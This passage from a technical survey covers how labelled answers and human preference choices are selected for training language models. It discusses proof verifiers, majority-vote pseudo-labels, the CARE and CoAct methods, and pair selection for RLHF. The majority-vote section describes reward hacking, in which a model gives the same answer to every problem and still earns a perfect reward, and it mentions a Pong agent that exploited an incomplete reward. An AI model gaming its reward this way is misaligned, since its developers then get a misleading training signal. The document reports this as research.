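DeepSeek built its meta-verifier to fix the problem shown by the gap between the last two columns. The test is harder than everyday grading because the researchers had kept plausible proofs on which another verifier's verdicts varied. GPT-5.5 also made the opposite mistake, rejecting 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as a real error.

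Expert labels can improve on this. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert annotations to create their verifier. With eight checks for each of the 94 held-out proofs, it caught 85.0% of the flawed proofs and accepted 79.4% of the valid ones. On the same proofs, GPT-5.5 caught 80.0% of the flawed ones and accepted 63.2% of the valid ones.

Most of the uncertain proofs chosen for the experts were flawed, so adding more of them raised the share of flawed proofs caught from 72.1% to 79.8% but lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 66.1% to 56.8%. To correct this, the researchers had models repair about 1,200 flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, which gave the verifier more valid examples. Acceptance of valid proofs rose to 81.4%, while the share of flawed proofs caught fell only slightly, to 77.0%.

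Small differences in a score are harder to judge, even for people. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and asked models to mark the solutions from 0 to 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Two experts reached 0.76, though they gave the same mark only 58% of the time. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. The best model scored 0.53 without either, and DeepSeek's verifier also works without them. Taking the most common of 16 marks helped only slightly.

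Human labels contain errors too, which can make a good verifier look worse than it is. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that human graders had passed but GPT-5 had rejected under pessimistic verification. In nine, GPT-5 found a critical error that the graders had missed. Another nine had minor flaws, and the other two objections were nonsense. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. Experts can therefore use a strong verifier to help check their grading, though reviewing a weak one's objections would mostly waste their time.

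### Where people still check

*ProofVerifier* (2026) describes a training set labelled by agreement among several models, with people auditing the labels in stages. This approach cut the annotation work more than twelvefold. Unlike DeepSeek's leftover rule, an audit can catch errors that all the models agree on, if the sample includes some of them.

MathArena's BrokenArXiv benchmark avoids grading difficult proofs by asking models to prove claims that are known to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the model acting as judge only has to recognise whether the response claims to have one. Human reviewers check the questions before they enter the benchmark.

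Organizers still pay experts to read proofs in new research mathematics. The systems in First Proof's second round already used models to check and criticise their own work, yet some spent almost $1,000 on a problem and got it wrong, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The expert referees sometimes disagreed with each other. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used their reports to build a test for automatic graders, keeping only the solutions on which they agreed.

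The third round, in October 2026, again had two or three referees for each submission. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, got nine of ten problems right and GPT-6 Astra got seven. The paper's own system, Ansatz, attempted the same problems outside the official evaluation. A language model compared Ansatz's results with the published answers, and the researchers note that these grades are not reviews of the proofs.

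## Choosing which correct answers to pay for during reinforcement learning

A program can check short final answers, but somebody has to work out the correct answers first, which can be expensive in a specialised field. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied how to train with fewer of these answers. In their setting, reinforcement learning with active verifiable rewards (RLAVR), developers buy the answers to some training problems, choosing which ones as training goes on. For other problems, the model's majority answer serves as a pseudo-label.

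An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the CARE method, using answers to a fifth of the problems, scored within a point of one trained on every answer. Choosing the same number of answers at random did no better than using none. No person took part in the experiment. The answers came from DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems with known answers, and the experimenters revealed an answer only when a selection rule picked its problem.

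### How a group of attempts becomes a training signal

Wang and colleagues trained their models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and a program scores each attempt 1 or 0. GRPO then compares each attempt with the rest of its group. The advantage of attempt $g$, with score $r_g$, is

$$A_g=\frac{r_g-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

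where $\bar r$ is the group's mean score and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is +2.65, because right attempts get larger advantages when they are rarer. If all eight have the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem in that round.

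Majority-vote training scores each group of attempts against the group's most common answer instead of the true one, and changes nothing else. If the majority is right, the advantages are exactly those the true answer would give, so buying that answer would make no difference. But if the majority is wrong, training rewards the attempts that share the mistake and penalizes any that were right.

### Why voting helps at first and then fails

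In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k with majority-vote rewards. Early in training, it matched or beat a copy trained with the true answers on three sets of competition problems. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Adjusting the training settings only delayed the fall. With the most stable settings they found, accuracy fell after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

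The early gain comes from sharpening. Let $p$ be the share of a model's attempts that end in the majority answer. If training fully optimized the majority-vote reward before the next vote, the new share would be

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p},$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the current model. With $\beta=1$, a share of 0.60 rises to 0.80 and then to 0.92. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. A model that was right on 60% of its attempts at a problem becomes right on nearly all of them, and one that was wrong on 60% becomes wrong on nearly all. When He and colleagues trained on 25 problems one at a time, using a related reward for confidence, the model's top answer changed between right and wrong on only three.

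With sharpening alone, accuracy should level off once the model has settled on the first majority answer to every problem. Sharpening doesn't explain why accuracy collapses or why the number of problems matters. Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes this to the weights that all the problems share. With $N$ problems, each one gets only $1/N$ of the training that would sharpen its own answer. But all the problems contribute at once to a change that moves every answer the same way, such as a general preference for a particular number. While the model is undecided on many problems, a small drift of this kind grows. With few problems, each settles on its own answer before the drift becomes large, but with many they settle more slowly and the drift has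 time to dominate. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every problem and still receives a perfect majority-vote reward.

In Ding's simplest model, with two possible answers and three votes per problem, the drift grows only while the preferred answer has a probability below about 0.79. Less confident models should therefore collapse with fewer problems. A small Transformer trained to compare sums of digits behaved much as the theory predicts. It never collapsed when its design cancelled any push common to all the answers, and it collapsed again when Ding restored a strong enough common push. Measurements taken before training predicted the outcome less well, matching it in 71% of cases. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced stopped the Transformer from giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers began to follow another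 pattern unrelated to the task.

Wang and colleagues found that training stayed stable when they excluded every problem with a wrong majority answer, so wrong pseudo-labels were necessary for the collapse in their experiments. When they kept those problems, the pseudo-labels became less accurate before the model's test scores dropped sharply. This is consistent with Ding's account, because when drift changes the majority answer from right to wrong, the next pseudo-label is also wrong.

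Wrong labels don't always do this much damage. He and colleagues trained on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and scores on two other sets of competition problems still rose. With thousands of problems, though, developers need a way to find the wrong labels that hurt training.

### What a true answer would change

Wang and colleagues measure the value of an answer by how much it would change the training signal. If $A_g$ is the advantage of attempt $g$ under the true answer and $\tilde A_g$ its advantage under the pseudo-label, the Corrective Advantage Gap is the distance between the two sets:

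$$s=\sqrt{\sum_{g=1}^{G}(A_g-\tilde A_g)^2},$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts.

Take eight attempts at one problem. Five share a wrong answer, two are right, and one is wrong in another way.

| Attempts | Advantage under the majority answer | Advantage under the true answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with the shared wrong answer | +0.77 | −0.58 | −1.35 |
| Two with the right answer | −1.29 | +1.73 | +3.02 |
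| One with another wrong answer | −1.29 | −0.58 | +0.71 |

The gap is $\sqrt{5(1.35)^2+2(3.02)^2+0.71^2}\approx5.3$. More than half of the sum under the root comes from the two correct attempts, which the majority vote would have penalized.

Now suppose the same five attempts share a wrong answer, but the other three are wrong too. All eight score 0 against the true answer, so every advantage is zero. The gap is then the size of the majority-vote advantages, about 2.8. Buying this answer prevents a harmful update, but it gives the model no successful attempt to learn from.

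When five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer, the gap is 2.8 if none of the other three is right, 4.9 if one is, 5.3 if two are and 5.7 if all three are. It also reaches 5.7, the maximum for eight attempts, when seven agree on a wrong answer and the eighth is right. A correct answer is therefore worth most on questions where most attempts agree on a wrong answer but at least one is right.

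Ranking by entropy instead would put the first problem much lower in the queue, because its 7–1 split has an entropy of 0.38 nats and the 5–2–1 split has 0.90. But buying the answers to all problems with 7–1 splits would be wasteful, because in most of them the majority may well be right and the gap zero.

The gap is also zero if all eight attempts give the same wrong answer. Each attempt scores 1 under the vote and 0 against the true answer, but GRPO turns both sets of scores into advantages of zero. The model might still learn something about such a problem from a worked solution, but it can't learn from a bare answer until at least one attempt succeeds.

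Wang and colleagues proved that a larger gap lowers the upper bound on how closely the update from the pseudo-label can match the update from the true answer. In the 5–2–1 example, the two sets of advantages have a correlation of about −0.75. If every attempt has an equally large and independent effect on the weights, the two updates point in largely opposite directions. The bound is weaker when the attempts' effects are very uneven.

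They also compared selection rules that chose only among problems with a wrong majority answer, so the rules differed only in which mistakes they selected for paid correction. Choosing by the true gap improved the model most, and training still collapsed with the other rules.

### Trust, buy or drop

Nobody can calculate the gap without the answer, so CARE (correction-aware reliability estimation) predicts it with two small neural networks. They use information that training produces anyway, including the model's internal activations, the lengths of its attempts and the way its answers divide. Each training step goes as follows:

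1. The model makes eight attempts at each problem in a batch of 64.
2. The first classifier estimates the probability that each majority answer is right. CARE trusts the problems with the highest probabilities and trains on their majority answers, multiplying the advantages by the estimated probability so that doubtful labels count for less.
3. For the remaining problems, the second classifier estimates how many of the minority attempts are right, and CARE calculates the expected gap from that. It buys the answers to the problems with the largest expected gaps, up to the budget.
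4. CARE drops all the other problems from the update.
5. The bought answers help train the model and both classifiers.

In step 3, for example, suppose five attempts agree and the second classifier gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 that none, one, two or three of the others are right. The expected gap is then about 4.0. Predicting the count worked better than predicting the gap directly.

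For the two larger Qwen models, CARE trusted a quarter of each batch and, with a budget of 20%, dropped more than half of the problems. For the smallest model, whose reliability was harder to predict, it trusted a tenth and dropped about 70%.

CARE does not regularly check the labels it trusts. After a short warm-up, it buys answers only to problems that the first classifier has rejected, so a confident mistake that the classifier accepts never enters the classifier's training data. CARE could spend part of its budget on checking a random sample of the trusted labels, much as OPV's developers did.

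### Results with a fifth of the answers

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent. The four middle columns use a 20% budget. In every column except CARE's and the last, the remaining problems keep their majority-vote labels.

| Model | No answers | Random | Entropy | True gap known | CARE | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
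| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.0 | 32.2 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.5 | 35.5 | 36.9 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Phi4-mini-instruct | 26.3 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 27.6 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

The 8-billion-parameter model scored 25.4% before this training. Majority voting alone added about 11 points, and CARE added 7 more. Those 7 points are nearly nine-tenths of the difference between training with no correct answers and training with all of them. For the 4-billion-parameter model, CARE closed only a little over half of that difference. CARE's stated aim is the best checkpoint in a run, which is a lenient measure for methods that collapse later.

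CARE beats a rule that uses the true gap to buy the most valuable answers. That rule also trains on all the leftover majority-vote labels, including the wrong ones, whereas CARE drops a problem if it neither buys the answer nor rates the majority-vote label as reliable. The comparison therefore mostly reflects the harm from training on leftover labels, rather than how well CARE predicts the gap.

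For the same reason, the 8-point lead over random selection on the largest model isn't entirely due to choosing better answers to buy. When Wang and colleagues removed the pseudo-labelled problems from the other methods, they all improved, and CARE beat most of them rather than all. The choice of answers still had some effect, since CARE did worse when a random draw replaced its second classifier.

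The differences were much larger on knights-and-knaves puzzles, which ask who is lying and who is telling the truth. Majority voting, which left wrong votes uncorrected, lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 12.4% to 9.4%, and buying a random fifth of the answers still lowered it to 10.5%. Knowing the true gap raised accuracy to 82.9%, CARE raised it to 91.0%, and buying all the answers raised it to 92.7%.

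Waiting for real annotators would be a bigger problem here than in the earlier cases, because CARE chooses problems during each training step. Training the 4-billion-parameter model for roughly 540 steps took about 22 hours. To keep the computers from standing idle, annotators would have to solve about 13 problems every two and a half minutes.

PivotTrace, the method in *Smart Picks in the Dark*, avoids the wait by sorting the problems once, before training. It looks for places in a chain of thought that the model's attention keeps returning to, which tend to be where the model switched to a different line of reasoning. It sends problems with many such places to annotators, labels those with a moderate number by majority vote, and leaves out those with few as too easy. It sets the thresholds using a small labelled sample. A model trained with under a third of the annotators' answers did better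 than one trained with all of them. *Smart Picks in the Dark* also reports that when problems were chosen at random, over 67% of the answers bought would be for problems the model already answered consistently and correctly. But because PivotTrace sorts the problems before training, it can't take account of what the model learns later.

### When older selection rules match random choice

Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn More with Less*, tested standard selection rules without pseudo-labels, training only on the selected problems from MATH or GSM8K. The datasets' stored answers again took the place of an annotator. The first experiment selected 10% of the MATH training problems for a half-billion-parameter model. Random selection gave 31.0% accuracy, and four other rules, based on uncertainty, variety or a language model's assessment of each problem, gave between 30.4% and 31.1%. Training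 on every problem gave 33.2%.

The result was similar for larger models when a rule chose 30% of the problems before training. The next table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH, in percent. Perplexity is high when a model gives low probability to the words it wrote. Entropy here measures the model's uncertainty about each next word, not the spread of final answers.

| Selection rule | Chosen once, before training | Chosen from each batch during training |
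|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| Highest perplexity | 71.0 | 72.1 |
| Highest entropy | 70.3 | 71.8 |
| Uncertainty consistency | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| All problems | 73.2 | 73.2 |

So the classic rules fail only in the first column. When the current model ranked the problems during training, perplexity beat random choice by nearly 4 points, although random choice also scored lower in that setting. Wang and colleagues, who also selected during training, found no clear benefit from entropy. However, they measured entropy differently and kept unselected problems in training with majority-vote labels, which may have hidden any gain.

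The last rule to choose a subset, uncertainty consistency, is Yi and colleagues' own. It favours problems on which the model is more certain about its right attempts than its wrong ones. For selection before training, they made 64 attempts at each problem and calculated the correlation between perplexity and correctness:

$$r=\frac{\bar U_1-\bar U_0}{s_U}\sqrt{\frac{K_0K_1}{K^2}}.$$

Here $\bar U_1$ and $\bar U_0$ are the average perplexities of the $K_1$ right and $K_0$ wrong attempts, $s_U$ is the standard deviation across all attempts, and $K$ is their total number. Suppose two right attempts have perplexities of 1.2 and 1.4 and two wrong ones have perplexities of 1.8 and 2.0. The correlation is then −0.95, and the rule would select the problem. If the right and wrong attempts swapped perplexities, the correlation would be +0.95. Training on a right attempt that the model considered unlikely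 can change the weights abruptly, and Yi and colleagues found that such problems made training less stable.

A serious drawback of this rule is that it doesn't reduce the number of answers needed, only the number of problems used for training. Applying it requires checking which attempts are right, so someone must supply each problem's answer first. The version used during training relies on GRPO advantages and has the same requirement. Perplexity requires no answers, and in the second column it came within a point of uncertainty consistency.

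Choosing problems by difficulty alone worked worse than choosing them at random. When Yi and colleagues chose the 30% of MATH problems that the 7-billion-parameter model failed most often, accuracy was 68.3%. The model probably never solved many of the hardest problems, and GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every attempt fails.

### Mixing bought labels with the model's own

*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) combined the two kinds of label in a different form of training, direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely, without a separate reward model. The model wrote eight responses to each problem. CoAct took one with the most common answer as the better response and one with the least common answer as the worse.

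In each of four rounds, CoAct sent 300 pairs to an annotator for checking. Some came from problems on which the responses disagreed most. Others came from problems on which the responses mostly agreed, but which produced internal activations unlike those for problems the model had already solved correctly. This second group was meant to catch confident errors, and in the fourth round about 83% of Llama3-8B's self-labels for the grade-school problems in it were wrong. CoAct trained the model on the checked pairs and the consistent pairs it had not sent for checking. It also had the model write new problems similar to some of those it had solved.

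The annotator was GPT-5, which was given the reference answers. Xu and colleagues got similar results when GPT-5 annotated without them, and concluded that strong models can effectively replace people. But they did not compare either version with human annotators, and the tasks had definite answers that a much stronger model could often work out.

The headline gains of 8 to 13 points are relative to the models before this training. After four rounds, CoAct beat the best competing selection rule by 0.3 to 4.8 points across two models and three datasets. On grade-school problems, Llama3-8B improved from 23.5% to 43.6% with CoAct, compared with 34.6% with random selection and 39.4% with the best competing rule.

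As with CARE, much of CoAct's lead came from how it used the problems nobody had labelled. With only the 1,200 checked pairs, it scored 36.4% on the grade-school problems, below the best competing rule. Adding self-labels raised the score to 41.2%, and adding new problems as well raised it to 43.6%.

Xu and colleagues also derived a rule for when self-labels should help. With $N_o$ correct labels and $N_a$ self-labels that are wrong at rate $\epsilon$, adding the self-labels should reduce the trained model's shortfall from the best possible one by a factor of at least

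$$\sqrt{1+\frac{N_a(1-2\epsilon)^2}{N_o}}.$$

With 300 correct labels and 3,000 self-labels, the factor is about 2.1 if 20% of the self-labels are wrong, but only 1.05 if 45% are. The formula assumes random errors, but a model's own errors tend to follow patterns, so the real benefit could be smaller or even negative.

The same problem appeared on the harder MATH problems, where Llama3-8B began at 4.6%. After one round, CoAct reached 8.5% and random selection 11.4%, and CoAct did not take the lead until the third round. Xu and colleagues attribute the slow start to unreliable self-labels from a weak model. A model that is mostly wrong needs outside answers most, and its majority votes are the least useful for supplementing a small number of them.

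Developers have begun to build these choices into shared software. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Zhejiang University and Ant Group that can select problems, generate pseudo-labels, and filter or correct unreliable labels during training. In one business test with the number of labels fixed at 500, better use of the unlabelled examples raised the score on a credit-assignment task by up to 14 points.

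## Choosing which pair of answers a person compares

Many requests to a language model, such as for a summary or an explanation, have no single correct answer for a person to provide. People can still say which of two answers they prefer, and RLHF trains the model on those choices. Sixteen answers to one prompt make 120 possible pairs, so developers have to decide which pair a person should compare.

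*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that trained a model on fewer than 20,000 choices and matched one trained conventionally on 200,000. A reward model made all the choices in place of people. The method needed fewer choices partly because it selected which pairs to compare and partly because it continually updated the model being trained.

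### What one choice reveals

The formula given earlier for turning scores into choice probabilities is called the Bradley–Terry model. It is often written as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, the probability that a person chooses the first answer is 4.48/(4.48 + 1.65), or about 0.73. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players predicting how often the stronger one wins.

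In this formula, a large enough lead makes the choice almost certain, but people sometimes click the wrong button even when one answer is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that the person chooses at random, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 0.71, and caps the probability at 0.95. The basic model also assumes that all annotators have the same preferences. Liu and colleagues describe versions that give each annotator a reliability factor, so that developers can choose both the annotator and the pair.

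A choice that the reward model can already predict adds little information. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first answer. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. The information also depends on how much the two answers differ in the features the reward model uses to score them. If two answers make the same point in slightly different words, $p$ is near 0.5, but a choice between them adds almost no information.

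### Selecting by disagreement

Christiano and colleagues chose pairs with the variance rule described earlier, which selects those on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most. They tested the rule by replacing it with random selection, using simulated choices based on the true scores, with 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Random selection worked better on some tasks. They thought it would be better to select pairs by the expected value of knowing the person's choice, but left that for later work.

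The 2017 experiment gave stronger support for collecting comparisons throughout training than for selecting them by disagreement. In another test, all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, and the resulting reward models captured only part of each task. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely.

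### A first test on a language model

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested several selection rules on Gemini Nano, a small Google model. Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and a rule selected two of them for comparison. The resulting choices were used to train only the reward model. The researchers measured progress by using the reward model to pick the best of 100 new answers and recording how often a simulator preferred that answer to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

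The variance rule was called "infomax" because it is meant to get the most information from each choice. The main alternative, double Thompson sampling, draws one member of a ten-member ensemble at random and takes the answer that member scores highest. It then draws again to choose the second answer, repeating the draw if that answer is the same as the first. Both answers therefore have some chance of being the best.

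Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it used comparisons to learn exactly how bad the poor answers were, which didn't help to find the best one. Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 comparisons to match the result of 30,000 comparisons of randomly sampled pairs.

### One batch in the 2026 method

The 2026 experiment used a larger model, Gemma, with nine billion parameters, and trained both it and the reward model. The uncertainty estimates came from 100 small output heads on one shared network. Each head adds a trained part to a fixed random part, so the heads' predictions differ at first and converge as the heads learn from the same choices. Together, the heads add less than 5% to the size of the reward model.

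One batch goes as follows:

1. The language model writes sixteen answers to each of 64 prompts. It draws each next word, or piece of a word, from its five likeliest options, so the answers vary.
2. For each pair of answers to a prompt, all 100 heads predict the probability that a person would choose the first.
3. The algorithm selects the pair whose predictions vary most and submits it for comparison. This gives one choice per prompt.
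4. The 64 choices update the main reward score and the shared network. The heads then train on the same choices while the shared network stays fixed.
5. The language model receives a small update based on the new reward scores, and the next batch begins.

At 64 choices per batch, 20,000 choices take a little over 300 batches. The simulator could supply each batch almost immediately, but with real annotators, training would have to wait while people read the 64 pairs of answers. Christiano and colleagues had avoided such waits by letting the agent keep training while contractors made the comparisons.

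One prompt in the paper asks whether a comment about water-rich foods is positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", so a choice between them would help settle how to answer the question.

The selection rule in step 3 is infomax, which had performed worse than double Thompson sampling two years earlier. None of the four methods in the 2026 comparison used double Thompson sampling, so we don't know which rule would have worked better there. Infomax's weakness may matter less when the language model is also learning, because the model should write fewer poor answers as training goes on.

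### The affirmative nudge

Earlier online methods often improved for a number of batches and then got rapidly worse, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". They prevented it with a small change to the training signal. For an answer $y$ paired with another answer $y'$, the signal is

$$P(y\succ y')-\tfrac12+\epsilon,$$

where $P$ is the reward model's prediction and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number, the "affirmative nudge". A positive signal makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

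Suppose the reward model gives one answer a 70% chance of being chosen. Without the nudge, the signals for the two answers are +0.2 and −0.2. With a nudge of, say, 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15. The model still learns to favour the better answer, but the positive signal is now larger than the negative one. This probably helps because lowering the probability of one answer doesn't determine what replaces it, and the probability can move to something worse.

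Developers can also go back to a version of the model saved before the decline, or make each update smaller. Asghari and colleagues tried both, and each gave a worse result than the nudge.

### How much comes from updating and how much from selecting?

The researchers compared four methods, using models of about the same size:

| Method | Which model writes the answers | How it selects a pair | When it updates the language model |
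|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | At random | Once, after collecting all the choices |
| Periodic | A newly trained model every 400 batches | At random | Retrains from the start every 400 batches |
| Online | The current model | At random from sixteen answers | After every batch |
| Online with selection | The current model | Highest variance across the heads | After every batch |

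The last two rows are the fairest test of the selection rule. Selecting pairs by variance gave a higher win rate than selecting them at random. Updating after every batch also helped, since the online method with random pairs did much better than the offline one. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, likewise concludes that periodic and plain online training helped but did not match the full method.

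The tenfold saving comes from comparing the first row with the last, so it combines both effects. Asghari and colleagues show the win rates as curves and don't give a separate saving for selection. The online methods had other advantages over the offline one. In addition to the compared pair, they trained the language model on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen answers and on answers to extra prompts that nobody had labelled.

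The periodic method could not have helped at 20,000 choices because it doesn't get its first new model until after 400 batches, or 25,600 choices. Until then, it collects the same kind of data as the offline method. Asghari and colleagues note that shorter periods work better but require retraining from scratch more often.

Other research also tends to favour collecting labels during training. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, describes a comparison by Tang and colleagues in which models trained online wrote better answers, but models trained offline were better at telling which of two answers people preferred. Larger models did not close the gap. *Humanline* (2025) adds that online training can perform better, but takes more time and computing power and is less stable.

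The advantage of online training depends on having something that can judge the new answers. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), online training did better than offline training in every setting when it could use the same judge that had labelled the offline data. With only a fixed set of human choices, developers have to train a reward model first, and online training may then lose its advantage. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that whether a model learned more from its own fresh answers or from existing ones depended on the model and how far its training had progressed. In some tests, a model called Zephyr learned more from existing answers.

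The reward model may account for much of the benefit. When Asghari and colleagues updated the language model directly from the choices, without a reward model, it did only somewhat better than the offline method. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also found that a separate model of people's preferences was critical to the advantage of training in repeated rounds. Such a model can score any number of new answers, so each human choice affects training on many answers beyond the pair the person compared.

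### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need a million choices to match offline training on a billion, a saving of 1,000 times. They did not measure this. They fitted a curve to each method's win rate and extended both curves. The formula was

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ choices, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to the results. A larger $b$ means that the win rate approaches 100% faster.

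For the saving to grow from 10 times at 20,000 choices to 1,000 times at a million, $b$ has to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If it were only 1.8 times as large, the projected saving would be about 230 times, so a modest error in fitting the curves would greatly change the projection.

The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 choices in the experiment, and it assumes that neither method levels off below a 100% win rate. In the 2024 experiment, all the curves appeared to level off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed this to the limited capacity of their reward models, which were much smaller than those in the 2026 experiment. A larger reward model might keep improving, but nobody has shown that it would do so up to a million choices.

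### The simulator made the choices and scored the results

Both Google experiments used a simulator instead of people to compare answers. In 2026, the simulator was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scored both answers, turned the scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and picked an answer at random using that probability. The researchers used a much larger model than Gemma so that its choices would be hard to predict, as people's choices can be.

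The same simulator measured the results. The win rate was the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the simulator would prefer the trained model's answer to the starting model's. The tenfold saving therefore shows that the method learned the simulator's preferences with fewer choices. If the simulator overrates a certain style, learning that style raises a model's win rate whether or not people would like it.

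In the 2024 study, an earlier version of the simulator, based on Gemini Pro, agreed with about three quarters of the human choices in a test set. When it judged the same pair twice, it chose the same answer only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Dwaracherla and colleagues interpreted this inconsistency mainly as disagreement between different people.

Christiano and colleagues compared simulated choices with real ones. On all but one of the robot tasks, a human choice was between half as useful and about as useful as a simulated one. On the remaining task, human choices worked better. On most of the Atari games, human choices worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. The researchers suggested that mistakes, differences between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling might explain the shortfall. Their simulator made no mistakes, so the drop in performance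 could be smaller when people replace a simulator that does.

The experiment also provides little evidence about reasoning in particular. Mathematics was only one subject among the 200,000 training prompts, which also covered writing, coding, summarization, science and other subjects, and the win rate combined them all. The paper includes one mathematics example, in which the task is to find how far a person walked at 10 km/h, given that they would have covered 20 km more at 14 km/h. The offline model set up the right equations but subtracted fractions incorrectly and answered 33.33 km, which was not among the options. The model trained with selected pairs correctly answered 50 km. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the difference, so it doesn't show how often either model solves such problems.

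### Pairs that differ in quality

A pair that is useful for training a reward model may be poor for training a language model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared selection rules for both uses. Thirty open-weight models wrote the answers, and a language model judged them. The researchers trained a language model on the chosen pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), and separately trained a reward model on them. The table shows the gains over the starting model, in percentage points.

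| Selection rule | Four general tests, DPO | Grade-school mathematics, DPO | Reward-model test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 2.4 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 1.6 | 1.1 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 1.1 | 22.4 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 12.7 | 5.5 | 31.2 |

Infomax did worse than random selection for DPO and about as well for the reward model, where the researchers treated differences of less than two points as noise. The next section covers other studies in which, as in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), selection brings little or no gain.

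Melikidze and colleagues introduced the last rule in the table. It draws twice from the reward estimates and pairs the answer ranked highest in one draw with the answer ranked lowest in the other. The two answers usually differ clearly in quality. Ordinary double Thompson sampling often pairs two strong answers, so the language model has less to learn from the contrast.

This may explain why infomax worked for Asghari and colleagues at Google but not here. DPO trains the language model directly on the selected pairs. Asghari and colleagues used infomax to choose which answers the simulator compared, but also trained the language model on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. They could therefore choose uncertain pairs for the reward model and pairs with clearly different scores for the language model.

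### Deciding whether a prompt needs a comparison

Google's method requests one comparison for every prompt, even if the reward model can already rank the answers well. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) skips some of those comparisons. The language model writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each member of a reward-model ensemble votes for the answer it scores highest. When the votes are widely split (high vote entropy), the system requests an outside label. Otherwise, the ensemble supplies a pseudo-label, which is used to train only the language model so that the ensemble doesn't learn from its own guesses. The system recalculates the entropy threshold for each batch.

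AERO also drops pairs that seem inherently ambiguous, which are those where the average entropy of the members' individual predictions is above 0.6 nats. For example, it drops a pair that every member rates at 0.5. This filter made only a small difference.

Choosing the right prompts mattered more. When Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts for labelling but chose them at random, the average win rate was lower at every number of labels they compared. They also tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where a different model judges the answers. Llama-3-8B scored 44.4% after training using AERO with 18,300 outside labels. The closest competing method, which also used an ensemble to select pairs, needed 27,300 to reach the same score, so AERO needed about a third fewer labels. No method was clearly best on the smallest Llama model.

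The outside labels again came from a reward model, but this one always gave the same choice for the same pair, so AERO's labels were less noisy than human ones. Singhal and colleagues leave tests with noisy or real human feedback to future work.

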